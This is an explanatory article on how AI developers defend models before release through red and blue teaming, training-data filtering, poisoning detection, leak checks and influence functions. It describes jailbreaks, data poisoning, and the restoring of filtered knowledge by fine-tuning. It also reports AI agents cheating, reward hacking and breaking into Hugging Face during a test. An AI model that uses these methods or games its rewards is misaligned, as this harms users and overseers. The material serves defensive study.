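# Blue teaming before deployment: how AI developers use training data, pre-release fixes, access terms and rate limits against attackers

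## What developers can do that attackers cannot, and the reverse

In AI development, blue teaming means fixing a model's failures before adversaries can use them. It follows red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model on the developer's behalf to find those failures. The colours come from Cold War military simulations that set "red" attackers against "blue" defenders, according to *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applied the term "blue teaming" to language models in this sense.

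Researchers have never fully agreed on whether red teaming includes repairing the failures it finds. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic counted repair as part of red teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) separates the two and mentions "violet teaming" for work that joins them. The distinction is practical because anyone who can send a model a question may find a failure, but only someone who controls the model can repair it.

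### From training data to a hosted service

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that store what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into six stages, which overlap in practice.

Developers begin by collecting text from across the internet. They delete duplicates, filter out some harmful material and try to keep track of where documents came from. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little training in how to respond. In post-training, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests, among other things, by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and using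 reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted answers and penalises unwanted ones. They usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

In the fourth stage, developers turn the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers often add a classifier at this point, a separate and usually smaller AI system that labels requests or replies as harmful or harmless and can block the harmful ones. Refusal training and classifiers are both safeguards, meaning anything that stops or limits misuse, including access rules and monitoring.

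The developer then deploys the model, either as a hosted service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. In a hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and customers use the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. After release, the developer monitors how people use the system and updates it.

### Who attacks a model, and for what

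The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their goals and by what they control. An ordinary customer can only query the model. Other attackers control part of the training data, or a web page that the model will read while it works. Attackers who can fine-tune or download the model control the model itself.

Some attackers want a model's help with something forbidden, such as a weapon or a cyberattack. They usually use a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of forbidden requests, which makes it far more valuable than one that works for a single question.

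Other attackers want private data. Models memorise some of their training data, and data extraction means getting a model to repeat private or secret text from it. The victim may be someone who has never used the model but whose email address was on a page in that data.

A third group of attackers uses poisoning, which means placing documents in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker chose. Developers gather text from so many public sources that outsiders have many places to plant these documents, and NIST notes that poisoning a relatively small share of the data can be enough. The planted behaviour may be a universal jailbreak that a particular phrase triggers.

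Finally, a competitor may want a copy of the model. NIST cites work showing that outsiders cannot recover a model exactly by querying it, and that even producing a model that behaves identically is computationally infeasible in general. A rough copy is much easier to make through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

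### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much developers and attackers can do depends partly on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes levels of access using terms adapted from software testing. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass through the network during a request) and the gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output), along with the ability to fine-tune the model.

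Papers differ on whether access to training data counts as white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* puts information about a model's development in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, includes the training data and the record of how the model was developed in white-box access, and gives the model's owner as the standard example of someone with that access. The distinction makes no practical difference to a developer, which has both the model and the data.

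### Four advantages of the developer

In their closing discussion, Perez and colleagues listed four advantages that a developer's own red team has over outside adversaries, and three that adversaries have over the red team. The framing of blue teaming as a contest of advantages comes from this list, published in February 2022. In their experiments, they attacked one chatbot, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model that relied for its good behaviour on a hand-written text placed before each conversation. They showed that one language model could write test questions that exposed another's failures, but they did not measure how much any of the seven advantages mattered. The list therefore supplies only the framing, and its claims have to be judged on their reasoning and on later evidence where there is some.

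A rate limit caps how many requests an account may make in a given time. Companies set these limits to reduce the load on their computers and to make the model harder to copy. A developer's internal red team is limited only by its computing budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that a particular failure appears in one reply out of 10,000. A customer allowed 200 requests a day would wait 50 days, on average, to see it once. A red team that sends a million requests over a weekend would see it about a hundred times, enough to notice what the bad replies have in common. Perez and colleagues added that a developer can lift the limit for outside testers who are helping it.

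**Access to the model and its training data.** If a chatbot prints what looks like someone's identity number, an attacker has no easy way to tell whether the number is real or made up. The developer can search the training data for it, a check that Perez and colleagues ran on their own chatbot. With access to the model's internals, the developer can also use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, while an outsider has to rely on trial and error. Researchers can inspect activations for signs of a behaviour that has not yet appeared in any reply. The developer can also have the model write attacks on itself. Perez and colleagues expected this to work well because a model that has memorised a person's address is also likely to ask about that person.

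Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed the research on outside testing. They reported that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and planted behaviours, while white-box attacks, which use access to the model's internals, can uncover dangerous abilities that question-and-answer testing misses entirely. They concluded that companies should give outside evaluators more access. The same findings imply that a developer who tests its own model only through the chat window gives up much of its advantage over attackers.

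A developer knows what its training data contains, including its biases and the kinds of contact details in it, and can aim its tests accordingly. Outsiders mostly do not know this, partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Security engineers call relying on such ignorance "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism. Perez and colleagues also doubted how much protection it gives, because an attacker can often develop an attack on another model and transfer it. They advised red teams to use their other advantages too.

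**Developers can fix failures before attackers find them.** "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" calls this "blue teaming" and describes it as perhaps the most important of the developer's advantages. A red team can test the model before any adversary has access to it. The developer can then repair the failures it finds by removing the training examples responsible, blocking certain phrases, or training the model away from its bad replies. The other three advantages help the developer find more failures, and find them sooner, but the model remains vulnerable until those failures are fixed.

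### Three advantages of the attacker

The attacker's basic advantage is that one success is enough. A red team has to worry about every possible attack, and the number of texts that someone could type into a chatbot is for practical purposes endless. Some simple probability shows how this eats into the developer's advantage of scale. If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each request, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent requests is

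1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Let *p* be one in ten million, again an invented figure. A red team that makes 500,000 requests has about a 5% chance of finding the failure. If the public then sends 100 million requests, the failure will occur about ten times. The calculation understates what both sides can do, because real attackers and red teams adjust each attempt based on the last one instead of drawing at random. But it does show why finding no failures in a very large test doesn't mean the model is safe.

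The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with leading companies to test their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. They had become harder to find, though. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one in the earlier system and over 7 hours in the later one. AISI expected a novice to need far longer. Developers can therefore make universal jailbreaks take much longer to find, but on this evidence none has yet made finding them impossible.

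Attackers may also cause harms that nobody on the red team thought of. An automated search finds only the harms its classifier can recognise, so a search that uses a hate speech classifier will miss misinformation. Perez and colleagues gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users had provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but, by its own account, had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Perez and colleagues proposed using classifiers that cover many harms at once and surveying widely what could go wrong, but neither method is guaranteed to find every harm.

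Who is on the red team also matters, because the public that uses the finished product is larger and more varied. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most employee red teamers have little training in languages, law, ethics or the social sciences, and that most testing happens only in English. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, all in the United States, but about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

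The attacker's remaining advantage is transfer, the tendency of an attack found on one model to work on another, so someone who has broken several chatbots already has attacks to try on the next. Perez and colleagues pointed out that even where old attacks fail, they can serve as examples for generating new ones. When they wrote, much of the evidence for transfer came from older research on image and text classifiers. NIST's later survey describes the same effect in language models: attackers can develop an attack using white-box access to a model whose weights are public, then use it against a closed one. Obscurity is therefore the weakest of the developer's four advantages, because hiding a model does little good if a similar one is public.

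### When each advantage can be used

The seven advantages do not all apply at the same time, so the table shows which ones apply at each stage of development. It includes the last tests before launch under system integration.

| Stage | What the developer can use | What attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Knowledge of the sources; the chance to remove documents before any model learns from them | Poisoning of public sources |
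| Pre-training | White-box access to early versions of the model | Practice on other models, for later transfer |
| Post-training | All four advantages: unlimited queries, full access, private knowledge, repair by further training | Practice on other models; poisoning, where many outside people supply the training examples |
| System integration and final tests | The same four, now on the complete system with its classifiers | Practice on other models; no queries yet |
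| Public release | Rate limits on customers; secrecy about the details | Queries; transferred attacks; unexpected harms; one success is enough |
| After release | Repairs to a hosted system; lessons from what users do | The same as at release, with growing experience of this particular model |

As the table shows, the developer moves first only against attackers who need to query the model. A poisoner acts earlier, before there is a model to test, and may have finished before the developer downloads the data. To counter a poisoner, the developer has to check the documents in that data, and NIST warns that detecting poisoned ones in a very large collection may be very difficult.

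The developer's best period for everything else runs from post-training to launch, and management decides how long it lasts. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to hold back a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a "Critical" model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Such rules give developers time for repairs, but launch schedules reduce it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. They judged that testers can often identify only the obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks. A company's own staff start earlier than outside evaluators,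 but they work towards the same launch date, and a failure found on the last day leaves no time for a careful fix.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cautions that a red team's findings can become outdated because models and systems change often once they are in use. The developer can turn each finding into a test that it repeats on every new version. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes a broader practice in which developers combine safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

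Developers can enforce rate limits and make later repairs only while they host the model, so they lose both options once they publish the weights. AISI adds that users can then cheaply remove the refusals and switch off any classifier. Even on a hosted service, rate limits hinder attackers more than they stop them. NIST advises caution about relying on query limits to prevent copying, because motivated and well-funded attackers can get around them.

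A developer can lose some of its secrecy when it lets outsiders test its model. Charnock and colleagues describe how testers with grey-box access could work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it returns, and how evaluators who serve several companies might carry know-how from one to another. They thought contracts, monitored access and similar precautions could probably contain these risks. A developer that shuts everyone out loses the people most likely to think of harms its own staff missed.

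Staff and computing power limit all four advantages. Unlimited queries cost money to run, somebody has to read the results, and white-box methods need specialists. AISI judged that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort and money a company had put into building, testing and deploying them. It found almost no relation between models' capability and how well they withstood attacks, with differences in capability accounting for about a tenth of the differences in robustness.

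## Cleaning the training data before the model is trained

If a developer deletes a document before pre-training starts, the model never learns from it. Removing the same knowledge after training is much harder. According to the Anthropic study *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), methods for making a trained model forget something tend to either leave the knowledge recoverable or damage useful abilities.

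How a developer searches the data depends on what it wants to find. Dangerous technical knowledge, such as text that would help someone make a biological weapon, has a recognisable vocabulary, although much of that vocabulary also appears in ordinary medicine. Private data often follows patterns that a simple program can match, such as those of phone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers, but a paragraph about somebody's illness does not. A document planted by a poisoner may have no telltale words or format, because the poisoner chose the wording and the developer doesn't know what behaviour to look for. In reinforcement learning, the data consists largely of tasks, each with a grader that scores the model's attempts, and the developer has to look for tasks that give full marks for cheating.

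### How a two-stage filter works

In principle a capable language model could read every document and judge it. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier, and the most accurate, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a large commercial model, was too expensive to run over a whole pre-training corpus. One way to reduce the cost is to screen every document with a cheap filter, such as a list of suspicious words, and pass only the flagged documents to a stronger classifier.

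Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus holds 1 billion documents and 10,000 of them are dangerous. The first screen catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The classifier has the same error rates on the documents that reach it, and the developer deletes the documents that both flag.

| | Dangerous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
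| Flagged by the cheap screen | 9,500 | about 10 million |
| Flagged again by the classifier and deleted | 9,025 | about 100,000 |
| Left in the corpus | 975 | about 999.9 million |

The classifier runs on only about 1% of the corpus. It clears most of the 10 million harmless documents that the screen alone would have deleted, but it also clears 475 dangerous documents that the screen had caught. The developer still deletes about 11 harmless documents for every dangerous one, because harmless documents outnumber dangerous ones by 100,000 to one in the original corpus.

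A developer more worried about missing dangerous documents could delete every document that either test flagged. That would leave only 25 dangerous documents in the corpus, but it would also delete nearly 20 million harmless ones and require running the classifier on almost every document.

These sums assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. A harmless document caught by the list of biological terms is probably about biology, so the classifier will be more likely to wrongly flag it than a recipe or a football report. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of such documents, the developer would lose a million harmless documents instead of 100,000. The sums also don't measure how much a model would learn from the 975 dangerous documents left behind. Somebody has to train a model on the filtered data and test it to find out.

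### What filtered models no longer knew

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford filtered biology related to weapons out of the training data. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics. Any document in the corpus with two or more of the terms could then go to a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples. More than 90% of the corpus passed the word list and needed no further checking. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

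The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. From the main pre-training corpus, they deleted every document the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier to restore any. They compared the two designs only in a shorter final phase of pre-training, which uses more specialised text. In that phase, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the word list and classifier together removed 4.96%.

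O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) of filtered data, and a comparison model on the same amount of unfiltered data. They tested the models on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about material close to weapons knowledge but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

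In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but a safeguard called circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge somewhat better than filtering did. Developers add circuit breaking after pre-training to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Filtering caused no apparent loss in reading, common-sense reasoning or general knowledge outside biology, but the researchers warned that deleting so much text might change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

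Anthropic's study found a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered to remove knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points). Since guessing scores 25%, filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over chance. The researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the results for mathematics were noisier.

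The two studies used different models and different versions of the questions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Part of the gap probably comes from how much data each team was willing to delete. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered, whereas Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off that didn't noticeably reduce any harmless ability. O'Brien and colleagues also built their word list from WMDP's companion documents, so their filter matched the test unusually well. They acknowledged that they had not tackled the harder problem of deciding which biology is acceptable. Both studies tested whether models could recall facts, not whether they could help someone build a weapon.

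Chen and colleagues also tried a two-stage filter, which ran a classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after a much smaller one. The filter failed. The model trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. In earlier tests, the large classifier had scored 0.96 and the small one 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, where 1 is perfect. Those tests used examples written by a language model because no labelled documents were available. The researchers suspected that real web pages differed too much from the artificial examples, and that a written instruction captured the meaning of "harmful" less well than training on examples did. In the end they used the small classifier alone, despite its lower test score.

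Deleting a whole document because of a few sentences also wastes the rest of it. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, a follow-up by researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, filters individual tokens instead. The researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that filtering tokens removed it with less loss of other abilities than filtering documents did. They estimated that, at 1.8 billion parameters, reaching the same medical ability with the filtered data would take about 7,000 times as much computing power, while abilities in related fields survived. This effect is much larger than the one in Anthropic's earlier study, but it was measured on a small model and a different subject.

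Outsiders know little about how companies filter the data for their commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, in its published description of its 2025 open-weights model, mentioned filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pre-training data. Stella Biderman, a co-author of "Deep Ignorance", told the magazine that companies had the resources to filter but kept quiet about pre-training, partly because of copyright risks.

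### Training the knowledge back in

Filtering most clearly outperforms other safeguards when someone fine-tunes the model to restore the knowledge that was filtered out, which anyone can attempt if the model's weights are open. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards consistently failed within several hundred training steps (updates of the weights). They trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. These models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards.

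Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions. This is probably because safeguards added later suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, so a little training of almost any kind can bring it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material for the first time.

The researchers were cautious about how much protection this gives. Their longest fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two chips, and they noted that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They thought good training text might be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP questions and documents had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how much effort an attacker would need to build a collection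 that works. Different attacks might also have recovered more than theirs did. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work, so the evidence for this advantage comes mainly from one family of fairly small models.

O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen the effect of filtering by adding false information about the filtered subject. They had a language model rewrite the 24,453 documents used to build their word list to include errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of pre-training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the questions. The researchers suspected that even wrong text had made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

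### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the relevant abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. A model with a search tool could fetch such a passage itself.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied text, which is a good reason to combine the two safeguards. But none of the models withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

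The authors replied that a person could use the same search tool to find dangerous information without the model, so the model would add little. This is fair for a single fact, but a capable model can also explain what it finds and combine it with other material. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a company hosting a model could make use of this weakness by training the model without the dangerous knowledge, then connecting it to a restricted library only when serving trusted users.

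Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from pre-training data, and the resulting models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. Those researchers suggested that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, but a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

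If they are right, that limits the benefit of Chen and colleagues' proposal to also filter out papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its developers or game its rewards. A model trained that way might know fewer methods of deception but still be inclined to deceive.

### Finding planted documents in a growing corpus

A filter for dangerous knowledge can miss some documents and still be useful. Poisoning is harder to prevent, since a few hundred documents in a corpus of a billion may be enough to affect the model. Earlier research had usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more data, so an attacker has to plant more documents. For example, 0.1% of a billion documents is a million, which would be very difficult to plant.

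*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the assumption was wrong for the models trained in the study. These ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest training set, at 260 billion tokens, was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. An attacker needed about the same number of planted documents to produce the chosen behaviour, regardless of the size of the model or its training set.

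This makes planted documents harder to find in a larger corpus. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker needs only 100 planted documents and that reviewers read 10,000 documents picked at random. In a corpus of 10 million documents, the reviewers have about a 10% chance of finding at least one planted document. In a corpus of 1 billion, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and they would have to read a million documents to get it back to 10%. Inspection therefore takes more work as the corpus grows, even though the attacker still plants only 100 documents.

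An automatic filter avoids the sampling problem because it checks every document. But if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, reviewers have to separate at most 100 planted documents from 100,000 false positives in the smaller corpus and from 10 million in the larger one.

A filter that caught 95 of the 100 planted documents would leave five, too few for the attack to work on these assumptions. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,000, of which 100 would get through, and 2,000 is still a tiny share of a billion documents. The assumed 95% detection rate is also optimistic.

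Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Developers have a better chance of catching poisoned data there, because fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pre-training corpora and people can check a larger part of them. The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, well below the size of the leading models, so the claim that the number stays constant for larger models is an extrapolation. Still, the finding is a reason to check where documents come from as well as what they contain, and to keep records that let developers trace a failure back to its data.

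### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can pass on a trait that inspecting the data would not reveal. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it was obsessed with a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model on the numbers alone. Although the data never mentioned cats, the second model sometimes picked up the obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal and answering in cat puns.

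According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weights model. Other researchers later showed it in a small model from Google's Gemma family.

Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, the effect is less of a concern for developers who update all of a model's weights. The paper concentrates on open-weights models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. That also makes the explanation hard to check on the GPT models, where the effect was reliable.

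Where the effect does occur, a content filter can't catch it, because a list of numbers from a model with a bad trait looks like any other list of numbers. The developer has to know which model wrote the data. This matters because developers often use existing models to write training examples for new ones. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, one of OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning is that developers should be able to identify everything a misaligned model (one that doesn't reliably act as intended) has been used for, including writing data and grading other models, so that they can undo the effects if necessary.

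### Checking the tasks used in reinforcement learning

A few of those guidelines deal with a more obvious fault in the data. If a model can get the reward without doing the task, for example by finding a hidden answer key, training will teach it to do that, which researchers call reward hacking. The task's text may contain nothing dangerous, so a filter for harmful topics would not remove it.

A model rewarded for exploiting flaws in one training task can start breaking rules in other tasks. In an Anthropic experiment described in the Romanian news article *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (Financiarul), researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes. The model was then more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

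The same article looks at how OpenAI graded a test in July 2026, during which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent which could not solve a problem got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Trying to cheat therefore carried no extra penalty. Knox thought this was probably one of the reasons for the agents' behaviour. Although this was a test rather than a training run, a training task with the same scoring would have the same flaw.

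OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026, two months after that incident. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, although OpenAI described that standard as something to work towards.

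OpenAI recommended that AI agents clean the training sets and that people also review them, with further quality checks, The Indian Express reported. Developers should also adjust their graders to penalise attempts to exploit a task. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions from the people monitoring it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi also lists analysing earlier training runs among the recommendations. He judged that the full set of guidelines would be a great improvement on current practice, but not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

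Review can find many faults when they are common. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, wrote that two-thirds of the training environments the Chinese company Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 models had leaks in their Git logs. A Git log records past changes to a program, so a model may be able to find answers there that it is supposed to work out. Their short post doesn't explain how they arrived at the figure, and they have an interest in the problem because they were proposing an auditing service for Chinese developers. They also said that Chinese companies tend to put few people on this work, partly because project leads want senior researchers to improve the models' abilities.

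The number of tasks makes a full manual review difficult for any company. Developers run tens of thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises at once, according to Financiarul, and rely on other AI models to set them up and monitor them. Anthropic has committed to reviewing a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses in post-training for serious conflicts with the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It has also committed to describing the process in its published risk reports. Reviewers checking a sample would quickly find a fault as widespread as the one in Xiaomi's environments, but they could easily miss one in a handful of tasks, just as reviewers who read a small part of a large corpus can miss a planted document.

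On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, models' cheating rates in October 2026 ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. This wide range suggests that developers can reduce cheating. But the companies train their models differently in many ways, so these rates can't show how much of the difference comes from cleaner tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements were slowing its releases.

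## Using the training data to find and explain a model's failures

Filtering removes only what the developer knew to look for, so a trained model will still have faults that nobody predicted. The developer can then use the training data to answer narrower questions, such as whether a phone number in a reply belongs to a real person, or which examples led the model to comply with a request it should have refused.

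### Checking replies for leaked text

To check for leaks, the developer has the model generate a very large number of replies and searches the training data for passages from them. It sets aside matches that are also public, such as famous quotations and helpline numbers, and concentrates on the rest.

Perez and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their Gopher chatbot in 2022. A language model wrote 500,000 questions that people might use to start a conversation, and a program flagged any reply that shared 13 consecutive words with a training document. It flagged 1,709 replies, or about one in 300. In 106 of those cases the question had asked for a quotation, but many of the others were more concerning. When asked which books had influenced it, the chatbot copied a list of favourites from somebody's blog and presented them as its own. In 821 cases the matching words appeared only once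 in the corpus, so a passage can leak even if it isn't repeated in the training data.

A phone number is much shorter than 13 words, so to find contact details, the researchers generated 100,000 questions asking for each kind and searched the replies for text in the right format.

| | Replies containing one | Different ones | Also in the training data | In the training data exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
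| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 72 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 130 |
| US Social Security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | not reported |

The last row shows how hard it would be for an outsider to pick out a real number. Of the 825 Social Security numbers, 793 were not in the training data. Of the 32 that were, 31 looked like standard fakes, such as 123-45-6789, and one might be real.

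Outsiders can confirm some leaks by searching the web. Perez and colleagues found some source documents by searching Google for the matching words. This works only when the source is public, and an attacker looking for secrets wants documents that aren't public.

Some public matches still need attention. The phone numbers the chatbot gave out included about 200 public helplines, but it sometimes gave out a suicide helpline in the wrong context. It also gave out real mobile numbers, and a number on an obscure web page is public only in a narrow sense. A number's frequency in the training data was a useful guide to these errors. If a number appeared fewer than 100 times, the chatbot almost always used it in the wrong context, for instance as its own phone number.

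The method misses anything the model rewords, so a reply that paraphrased somebody's medical history would pass. The results also depend on the questions asked. Perez and colleagues found only one home address, apparently invented, and concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out real ones. The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because it covered one set of questions and only addresses in the format the program recognised.

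### Tracing a behaviour by text search

A text search of the training data can sometimes explain a bad reply as well as confirm a leak. Perez and colleagues noticed that their chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people, and they found the joke 546 times in the data. A developer could delete the documents containing the joke before training the next version.

Searching for exact words works only if the model repeats distinctive wording. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to search by a text's properties instead. The researchers used it to look for accidental patterns in the post-training data of Tulu-3, an open model, and found that maths questions in a special format triggered the phrase "I hope it is correct".

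Neither kind of search establishes what caused a failure. A chatbot might tell offensive jokes because of the general tone of a million forum posts. Deleting 546 copies of one joke would then stop it from repeating that joke, but it would still tell other offensive jokes.

### Estimating the influence of each example

The direct way to find out whether an example caused an output is to train the model again without it and see what changes. Doing this for every example would take one full training run per example, which nobody can afford. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for the influence of a training example *z* on an output *q*:

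influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. Its gradient, ∇*L*, shows how small changes to the weights would raise or lower that loss. If the weight changes that lower the loss on the example also lower it on the output, the score is high, and removing the example should make the output less likely. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. It corrects for the fact that a single example can move the weights much further in directions that barely affect the model's other predictions than in directions that would make them much worse.

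The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 49 quintillion numbers, too many to store or invert. Researchers therefore use approximations, the crudest of which leaves the Hessian out and compares gradients. K-FAC, a more faithful approximation, builds the Hessian from much smaller pieces for each layer of the network. Even with these approximations, the developer has to calculate a gradient for every training example it wants to score. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes existing attribution methods as struggling to scale to modern language models for this reason, and proposes using gradients of the model's internal representations instead of its weights.

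Even a perfect calculation would have problems. The formula assumes that training ended at a point where no small change to the weights could reduce the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Retraining the model on the same data in a different random order can also change the answer. Scoring examples one at a time can miss their combined effect. Removing one of the 546 copies of the dyslexia joke would barely affect the model, so every copy could get a low score even though the model learned the joke from them collectively.

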